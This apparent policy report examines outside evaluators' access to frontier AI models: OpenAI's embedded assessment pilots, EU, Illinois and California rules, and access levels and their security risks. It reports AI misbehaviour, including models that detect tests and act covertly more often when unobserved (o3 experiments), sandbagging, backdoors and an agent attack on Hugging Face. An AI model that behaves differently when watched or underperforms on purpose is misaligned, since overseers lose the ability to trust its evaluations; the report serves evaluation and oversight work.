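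Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can't redact findings just because they are unfavourable, but it can redact confidential details, including the evidence for a conclusion. A reader might therefore see a serious finding without much of the evidence for it.

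The rule on what employees say is stricter still. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reasonable argument for the rule is that people can misremember or say something wrong in passing. But the rule works badly for practices that leave no written record, the ones interviews are most likely to uncover.

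The engineer might never speak to Apollo anyway, because OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee with a complaint about management therefore couldn't discuss it in any depth without management first learning of the conversation.

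### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

In a shorter assignment, staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are to spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour after a model's main training. They will judge whether those tests are good and whether they cover enough. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They can also read selected non-public tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, the company's written arguments that a model is safe enough to use. They may also run some of their own tests.

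OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

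Transluce also can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious restriction because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that a model can do harm inside a company before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the public would not learn of it from the report. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. The committee sits above OpenAI's management but is still part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

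Disputes also end with the committee, and Transluce cannot appeal to an outside body. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Disagreements go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If that route fails, Transluce may take a concern directly to the committee. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

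METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and examine what OpenAI's monitors flagged, to find failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Although the subject is narrow, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run.

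OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their own software to watch training runs, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and improve alignment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. That may be excellent for safety, since the work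 can help repair models rather than only criticise them, but it offers less to a member of the public who wants to know whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On the plain meaning of Altman's words, it didn't. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, although it had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with a company it was about to work inside. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff tell one another when no assessor is listening.

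In response, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing the key safety claims. The company also says in its announcement that its protocols have to balance access against security and confidentiality.

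Security is a sound reason to vet people before they can query an unreleased model, and perhaps to make them work on OpenAI's own devices. It is a weaker reason to limit their conversations with staff, since an assessor whom OpenAI trusts with training data and model checkpoints could presumably be trusted to talk to an engineer who isn't on a list. Confidentiality, including staff privacy, is a better reason to keep outsiders out of Slack, but OpenAI could have compromised by, for example, letting assessors search the channels about the training run they are studying.

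The description of the agreements as a "first phase" also deserves some weight. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If they follow through on those terms, the first phase will look like a cautious trial, but some details are still unsettled.

In November, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, according to UA.News. By 4 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its report is brief, so it is hard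 to tell whether OpenAI had narrowed the agreed terms or Apollo was objecting to how OpenAI read them. One advantage of the arrangement is that Apollo could complain publicly while the pilot was still running. It had insisted on this freedom, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the deal.

OpenAI has more to lose from a refusal when assessors are free to describe restrictions, but that freedom helps only with questions someone has been assigned to ask. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four assessors could finish their work without any redactions, and the public would still not know whether it does. OpenAI's control over the questions may therefore matter more than its power to redact, though critics say more about redaction because it is easier to see.

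Control over the choice of evaluator has a slower effect. Apollo, METR and Transluce are credible choices, and thezvi, a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomes all four organisations. But an assessor that hopes to return for a second phase has reason to avoid a quarrel during the first, much as METR had in its four-company pilot. Such an assessor might drop a request for access that it expects OpenAI to refuse.

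### Three dismissals

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders, according to thezvi. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

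The former employees focus on Altman's promise of access. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access and scope. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote after the November announcement that Altman's phrase was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three argue that the structure of the new agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

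In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Koch (2026) treats the firings as a warning about self-policing in general. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he comes to the case with a settled view of such disputes. The former employees also have reason to think badly of OpenAI, which has its own reason to present the firings as a matter of confidentiality.

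Both accounts may be true. The employees could have broken a confidentiality rule, and that rule could have kept investigators from getting information they needed. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and with whom. But an OpenAI employee on the approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information with outside evaluators, and may well decide to say less. thezvi calls this a potential chilling effect and notes that it would exist whether or not the firings were justified.

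### What the other companies have offered

OpenAI acted under pressure. According to ITPro, California sued it in the same week as the announcement, and the attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Still, TecnoAndroid credits OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on an idea that came from Anthropic. Whether it was first depends on what counts as acting on the idea, since a METR researcher had already spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring.

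Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, had tried a different arrangement in August, before the accord. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, apparently with the auditing organisation AVERI, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This addresses evaluators' usual worry that a developer will train its models on their questions. Google DeepMind's researchers expect the guarantee to matter most for tests of hacking skill and tests by government bodies, where the questions may be sensitive. But the arrangement does not help an evaluator read internal records or interview staff.

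In June, three months before Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators and make sure that they have funding and sufficient access to models. The standards would limit whom a developer could hire, but it could still choose among the evaluators who met them.

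## Whom does the law admit?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to replace some of the developers' discretion with legal duties. But most of these duties, like the Illinois audit requirement, give no particular outsider a right to be chosen. Similarly, a large company must have a financial auditor, but an accountant it turns down can't insist on checking its books.

### The European Commission can demand access

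The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The Commission's AI Office may do so to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered isn't enough, or to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models (European Commission, *Article 92*). Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Under Article 101, these fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

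Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code, but leaves other details to later rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. This is close to what Sam Altman promised outside evaluators, but the Commission can fine a company that doesn't provide it.

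The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of the Commission's tests where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. UK AISI has to negotiate for the same protection.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can choose them in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and may keep a list of suitable applicants to appoint later without another selection procedure. It can use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. Or it can directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a model. It has 60 members with two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

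The independence rules could make it hard to recruit the most experienced evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against it even if the Commission wanted it to test a Google model. The Commission only has to take the contract into account, so it could still appoint Apollo. But a few organisations have done much of the outside testing of frontier models, and they needed agreements with developers to do it.

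A developer can object to an expert whom the Commission appoints by submitting reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment if these clearly prove that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. The regulation has no matching procedure for an expert whom the Commission passes over. That expert might complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU courts under general EU law, but the challenge would be to how the Commission ran its selection, and success wouldn't give the expert access to a model.

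Two other groups have limited procedural rights. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing the case. A developer facing a fine can see the evidence in the Commission's file. Some of that evidence may be confidential information from other companies, so normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. The regulation does not require anyone to publish an evaluation's results, so the public may never learn what the Commission found, even though it obtained access to the model in the public interest.

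### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission evaluates models when it sees a reason to. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers routine outside testing. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing is voluntary and they may prove compliance by other means. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

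That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess such a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, which apply when the model is already proven to be comparably safe or when the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

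To qualify for the first exception, a developer must show, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The earlier model can be the developer's own, so a company that releases a modest upgrade every few months might go some time without a new outside evaluation. This is reasonable if the upgrades really are modest, but two models can score alike and still behave differently in situations that the benchmarks don't cover.

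The second exception allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. Under the Code, the developer should start looking early, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a sentence from the Commission's first draft that committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The quoted sentence has no such exceptions.

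An "adequately qualified" evaluator needs expertise in the risk in question, technical skill at testing models, suitable information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give such an evaluator adequate access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's examples of this access include the model's internal activations, the scores it uses to choose each word, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. These go well beyond black-box access, but what counts as "adequate" depends on the test, and the developer is the first to judge what a test needs. Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels partly to make that judgement more predictable.

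Before release, the developer chooses its evaluators, and an organisation it rejects has no right of appeal under the Code. Access is more open after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model to look for risks. They must also publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, which may be stricter for more sensitive kinds of access, such as to a version with few safety restrictions. The university biologist who doubts a developer's virology tests could read the criteria, apply, and complain to the AI Office if the developer ignored them. But the developer writes the criteria and decides who meets them, so it could set strict criteria and still keep its promise to publish them.

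Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, or use their findings to threaten the company or its users. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This promise protects people who already have access under the scheme. Someone who tests the model without applying, or after a refusal, isn't clearly covered and has to rely on the researcher safe harbours discussed in a later section.

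### Illinois requires an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It requires each of them to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety rules, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets that description, whichever is later. The bill had hardly any opponents in the legislature, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a House vote of 110 to 0.

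The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Act creates no right for private parties to sue, so a rejected auditor can't use it to challenge the developer's choice.

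Once an auditor is hired, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no copies and keep them confidential. These materials include much of the internal evidence that outside testers usually lack. The auditor's right to test a model is less clear. The audit checks whether the company has followed the rules and its own safety framework, and an auditor could check much of that from documents. A company whose framework promises weak tests could pass its audit by carrying them out.

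Everyone else gets a summary and a redacted copy, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as confidentiality allows. Citizens can therefore expect to read these documents every year without requesting them, though they can't sue if the developer doesn't publish them.

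The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds nothing in the Act that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The attorney general might be able to obtain a copy through ordinary investigative powers, and the developer must keep one while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. But in a normal year, a private auditor chosen by the developer will see more than the government that required the audit. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can obtain the evidence itself.

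The Act also removes a small obstacle to testing before release. Developers must publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a new model, but giving the model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Outsiders can therefore test an unfinished model before the report is due. When the developer releases the model, its report must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part. A large developer that used none would have to disclose this, and may invite some to avoid the embarrassment.

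### California regulates the auditors

California is setting standards for auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and their proposed methods and measurements. The agency must consider applicants' ability to assess AI risks, their staff's expertise, how they handle conflicts of interest, and their independence from the companies they assess.

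The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help it write the standards and criteria. The engineers know how the systems work, and including rivals may stop one company from shaping the rules alone. But the companies share an interest in standards they can easily meet. The law lists consumer groups, labour organisations and universities among the bodies the agency should consult as appropriate, but doesn't guarantee any of them a place in the working groups.

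Designation gives an organisation a credential but little else. No developer is obliged to hire a designated organisation, so one could meet every criterion and never gain access to an AI company. The law gives developers a modest incentive, because an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The text provides no appeal for applicants who are denied designation, so they would have to rely on whatever review general Californian administrative law allows.

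The second law works more like a licensing scheme. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without first registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It probably includes an audit of whether a company followed a safety framework that state law requires, but probably not a test of whether a model can help with hacking if the developer commissions the test for its own purposes.

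To join the register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes its services in no more than 500 words and supplies its standard operating procedure. The harder requirements apply once it starts work. It can't audit anything it designed or operated for the client, so a firm that built a developer's monitoring software couldn't later assess that software. It can't assign a person who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Its report must state the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules count as meeting many of these standards, which may give large accounting firms an advantage over small specialist evaluators.

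AB 1405 gives auditors a right to contest one kind of exclusion, removal from the register for breaking the rules. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain why in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to correct the problem or dispute the decision. This protects an auditor's right to offer its services in California, but developers don't have to accept them.

Both laws may matter more later, when a legislature requires audits and approved auditors are already available. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards such requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

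### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers but does little for outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that neither it nor California's 2025 frontier statute requires independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pressed for an audit requirement in both states without success. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, expressly rules out private lawsuits. California's statute gives certain employees a stronger legal position than outsiders seeking information, because those employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

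Two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper cites as a sign that independent audits are being considered beyond Illinois. The draft has no legal force, but a federal statute could quickly affect the Illinois scheme. Illinois would let a developer declare that it was following federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits instead of the state's, if the federal rules were at least substantially equivalent. The voluntary White House Accord presumably wouldn't qualify, since it can't require an audit.

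### Vetted researchers and online platforms

None of these laws requires a company to give access to any outsider who applies to a public authority and meets fixed criteria. The EU already has such a scheme for online services. Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and to judge how well the companies are reducing those risks.

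A researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the platform has its EU base. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes it on. They have to show that:

- they belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit institute
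- they are independent of commercial interests
- they have disclosed who funds the research
- they can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal information
- the research needs the data they want, for the time they want it
- the project serves the purposes that Article 40 allows
- they will publish their results free of charge within a reasonable period.

If the application meets all these conditions, the coordinator must grant the researcher vetted status for that project and send the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way of meeting the request rather than simply refuse. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

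The coordinator, not the platform, chooses the researcher. If it rejects an application, it has to give reasons, and because it is a public authority, the applicant can ask a national court to review the decision. In the report's terms, this is a narrow entitlement. It belongs to people with a certain status, lasts for one project, and ends if they stop meeting the conditions.

The scheme has a short record because its detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. Researchers have had longer to try a simpler route in the same article, under which they apply directly to the platform for data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access. These cases show how a company can frustrate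 a legal duty through its application process. That is a reason to have a regulator decide on applications instead, though it isn't evidence that regulators will decide well.

### Could the same scheme cover unreleased models?

Some of the rules for platform researchers would transfer easily to AI evaluators. A regulator could judge an evaluator's independence, funding and security as readily as a platform researcher's. It would also help to give developers a deadline for objections and require them to suggest an alternative when they object. A developer that thought sending out a model's weights was too risky might offer supervised testing on its own premises, and the regulator could decide whether this was enough to answer the evaluator's question.

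A bigger difference is what the researchers study. Platform researchers study records of what has already happened on a service with millions of users. An unreleased model has no public users and may have few records beyond the developer's own tests, so evaluators need to run it themselves. This takes computing power and technical help from the developer's staff. It may also expose the model, and a developer that loses control of its weights can't get them back. A platform might use the exception for security and trade secrets occasionally, but it would probably come up in nearly every case involving an unreleased model.

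The eligibility rules would also fit AI evaluation badly. Universities and non-profits such as METR might well qualify as research organisations, but a commercial evaluator such as Scale AI would struggle to show that it was independent of commercial interests, however good its tests were. Requiring researchers to publish their results free of charge is sensible for platform data, but it could be dangerous for AI evaluations if the results showed which questions led the model to give useful advice on making a pathogen. A scheme for AI would need to let evaluators report some findings only to the regulator.

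Timing may be the hardest part to adapt. The 2025 rules give the coordinator 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and the platform's objections can add more. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. By the time a regulator had approved a researcher to test a model, the developer would probably have released it. Regulators could avoid this by vetting evaluators in advance, much as the Commission can with its standing list of experts, and settling the details of access when a model is ready. Evaluators on such a list would still need a rule entitling them to access, which the Commission's experts don't have.

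## How deep does access need to go, and what does it put at risk?

A rule entitling evaluators to test an unreleased model would also have to specify how much of the model they can access. Deeper access lets testers find things that queries alone would miss, but it also gives them more to leak, steal or damage.

### The model, information about it, and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. A developer can provide a lot of one but little of another.

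A tester with black-box access can easily miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks it 1,000 times has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing that answer. With grey-box access to the model's probabilities, the tester may be able to calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, at least if it is short enough to specify in advance. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses. This can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

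White-box access also lets a tester see the model's activations, which are the internal values it computes while producing an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. A tester can use these to search systematically for weaknesses. One such weakness is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors because nobody can try every possible input.

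Information about a model helps testers interpret their results. A low score on a biology test could mean that the developer kept the subject out of the training data, or only that it told the model not to answer in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Information matters even more after something goes wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted them to find out what had driven the agents' behaviour and how training had produced it.

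In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only the more obvious problems, using tests they already have. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work, and repeat the rest often enough to trust the results. But the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version they test may not be the one it releases.

Charnock and colleagues think that more access in one dimension can partly make up for less in another. Access to probabilities, for example, gives a tester with little time more precise results from fewer queries. But they don't think one dimension can replace another. A tester who had all the training data but could only query the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, and a tester who got access to the model's internals for four days might not have time to use them.

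### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. To see how they differ, suppose a model has done badly on a hacking test and the tester wants to know whether it lacks the skill, is refusing to use it, or is deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging").

At AL1 the tester has black-box access that goes beyond the public product. The tester can use versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse, read the model's chain of thought, and switch off its input and output filters. The developer also supplies the system prompt, an outline of the training data and a description of the safeguards. The tester can rerun the hacking test on a version that doesn't refuse and read its reasoning. If that version scores much higher, the first test missed a skill the model already had.

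AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the safety filters' responses and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. If the score is still low, the tester can fine-tune the model on hacking exercises. A sharp improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the skill, since a model normally needs more than a few examples to learn a difficult subject.

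At AL3, the tester can inspect and change the model's internal states (its activations), and can read full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data. With this access, the tester could train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, to check whether the model represents the hacking test as something to fail on purpose.

The minimum time is 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. Based on existing safeguards and practice in other industries, they also believe that developers could offer AL2 now without significant security risk, but nobody has tested this across many evaluators.

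### What companies have given

In practice, outside testers have often had less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had one week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, or less than a week according to a footnote. Either is about a quarter of the AL1 minimum time.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers in 2025 about the longest period and deepest access they had given any outside evaluator before release. OpenAI reported giving two to three weeks of access to GPT-5, including versions without refusal training or filters. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters off. xAI claimed it gave more than five weeks of access to Grok 4, including a version without refusal training, but didn't name its evaluators. The Chinese company Z.ai reported similar access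 to GLM-4.6, with no limit on queries. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 or for the models it examined from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their best cases, so a typical evaluator probably got less. All the access they describe is still black-box under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, because removing a filter doesn't let anyone see inside the model. Charnock and colleagues, relying on public information, found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, which is less than the five weeks xAI reported. xAI made its claim in a survey response, so both could be right.

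Government institutes have had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes filter scores, which belong to AL2. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model. That may already be out of date, since Goodfire would almost certainly need to see inside OpenAI's models to do the interpretability work the two companies agreed on in November.

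### Models that recognise a test

The case for white-box access has become stronger because models are increasingly able to detect tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that such a model may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A tester who sees only the model's outputs has no good way to tell whether it will.

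Apollo's best evidence comes from its project with OpenAI on covert behaviour. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which it speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first comparison, a tester who only ran the model would have recorded little more than half the misconduct that appeared after the edit. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow testers to edit a model's reasoning.

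Evaluators can no longer rely only on reading a model's reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

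Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This goes further than the evidence, which covers a few models and, in Anthropic's case, shows only a modest effect. Apollo also tests models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. But a tester can't tell from black-box results alone whether the assumption is too pessimistic, which is a fair reason to ask for more access.

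The argument also applies to some tests more than others. A model that completes a difficult hacking challenge has shown that it has the skill, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Good behaviour and failure are weaker evidence, because a model could produce either one only because it detected the test. White-box access is therefore most useful when a developer wants to rely on a reassuring result.

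Even then, it won't settle every doubt. A probe may respond to something that merely tends to accompany tests, such as an artificial writing style, and a model whose internal states have been altered isn't quite the same as the one the public will use.

Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule would be easier to apply than a general standard of "adequate" access, because the developer has already shown that this kind of access is possible and worth the effort. But a developer whose own testing was superficial would owe outsiders very little access.

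### What could go wrong, by type of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the fullest public attempt to map the dangers of access. It draws mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. RUSI consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models and private evaluators, not testing by regulators.

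They identify seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
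- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the evaluation ends, and someone exploits it.

Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, appears separately as a possible result of the others.

A matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. The summary counts six types of access, but the matrix splits them into eight rows. The table below shows which of the seven risks Hurel and colleagues rate as high for each row.

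| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Querying the model | Safety bypass |
| Reading its internals | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing its internals | Model manipulation; safety bypass; access persistence |
| System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access persistence |
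| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence |

Changing a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, while querying the model and seeing evaluation results are the least dangerous. This roughly supports the usual assumption that white-box access is riskier than black-box, with two qualifications. Fine-tuning counts as changing the model, but Charnock and colleagues place it at AL2, which they consider safe to offer now. The two positions are compatible if the tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's own servers. Evaluation results, though among the least dangerous overall, rate high for accidental exposure because they can list a model's known weaknesses.

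The ratings describe how much a type of access would help to cause a harm, not how likely the harm is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A few ratings are hard to follow. For instance, the matrix lists access persistence as not applicable to reading a model's internals, though an account left open would seem to matter there too.

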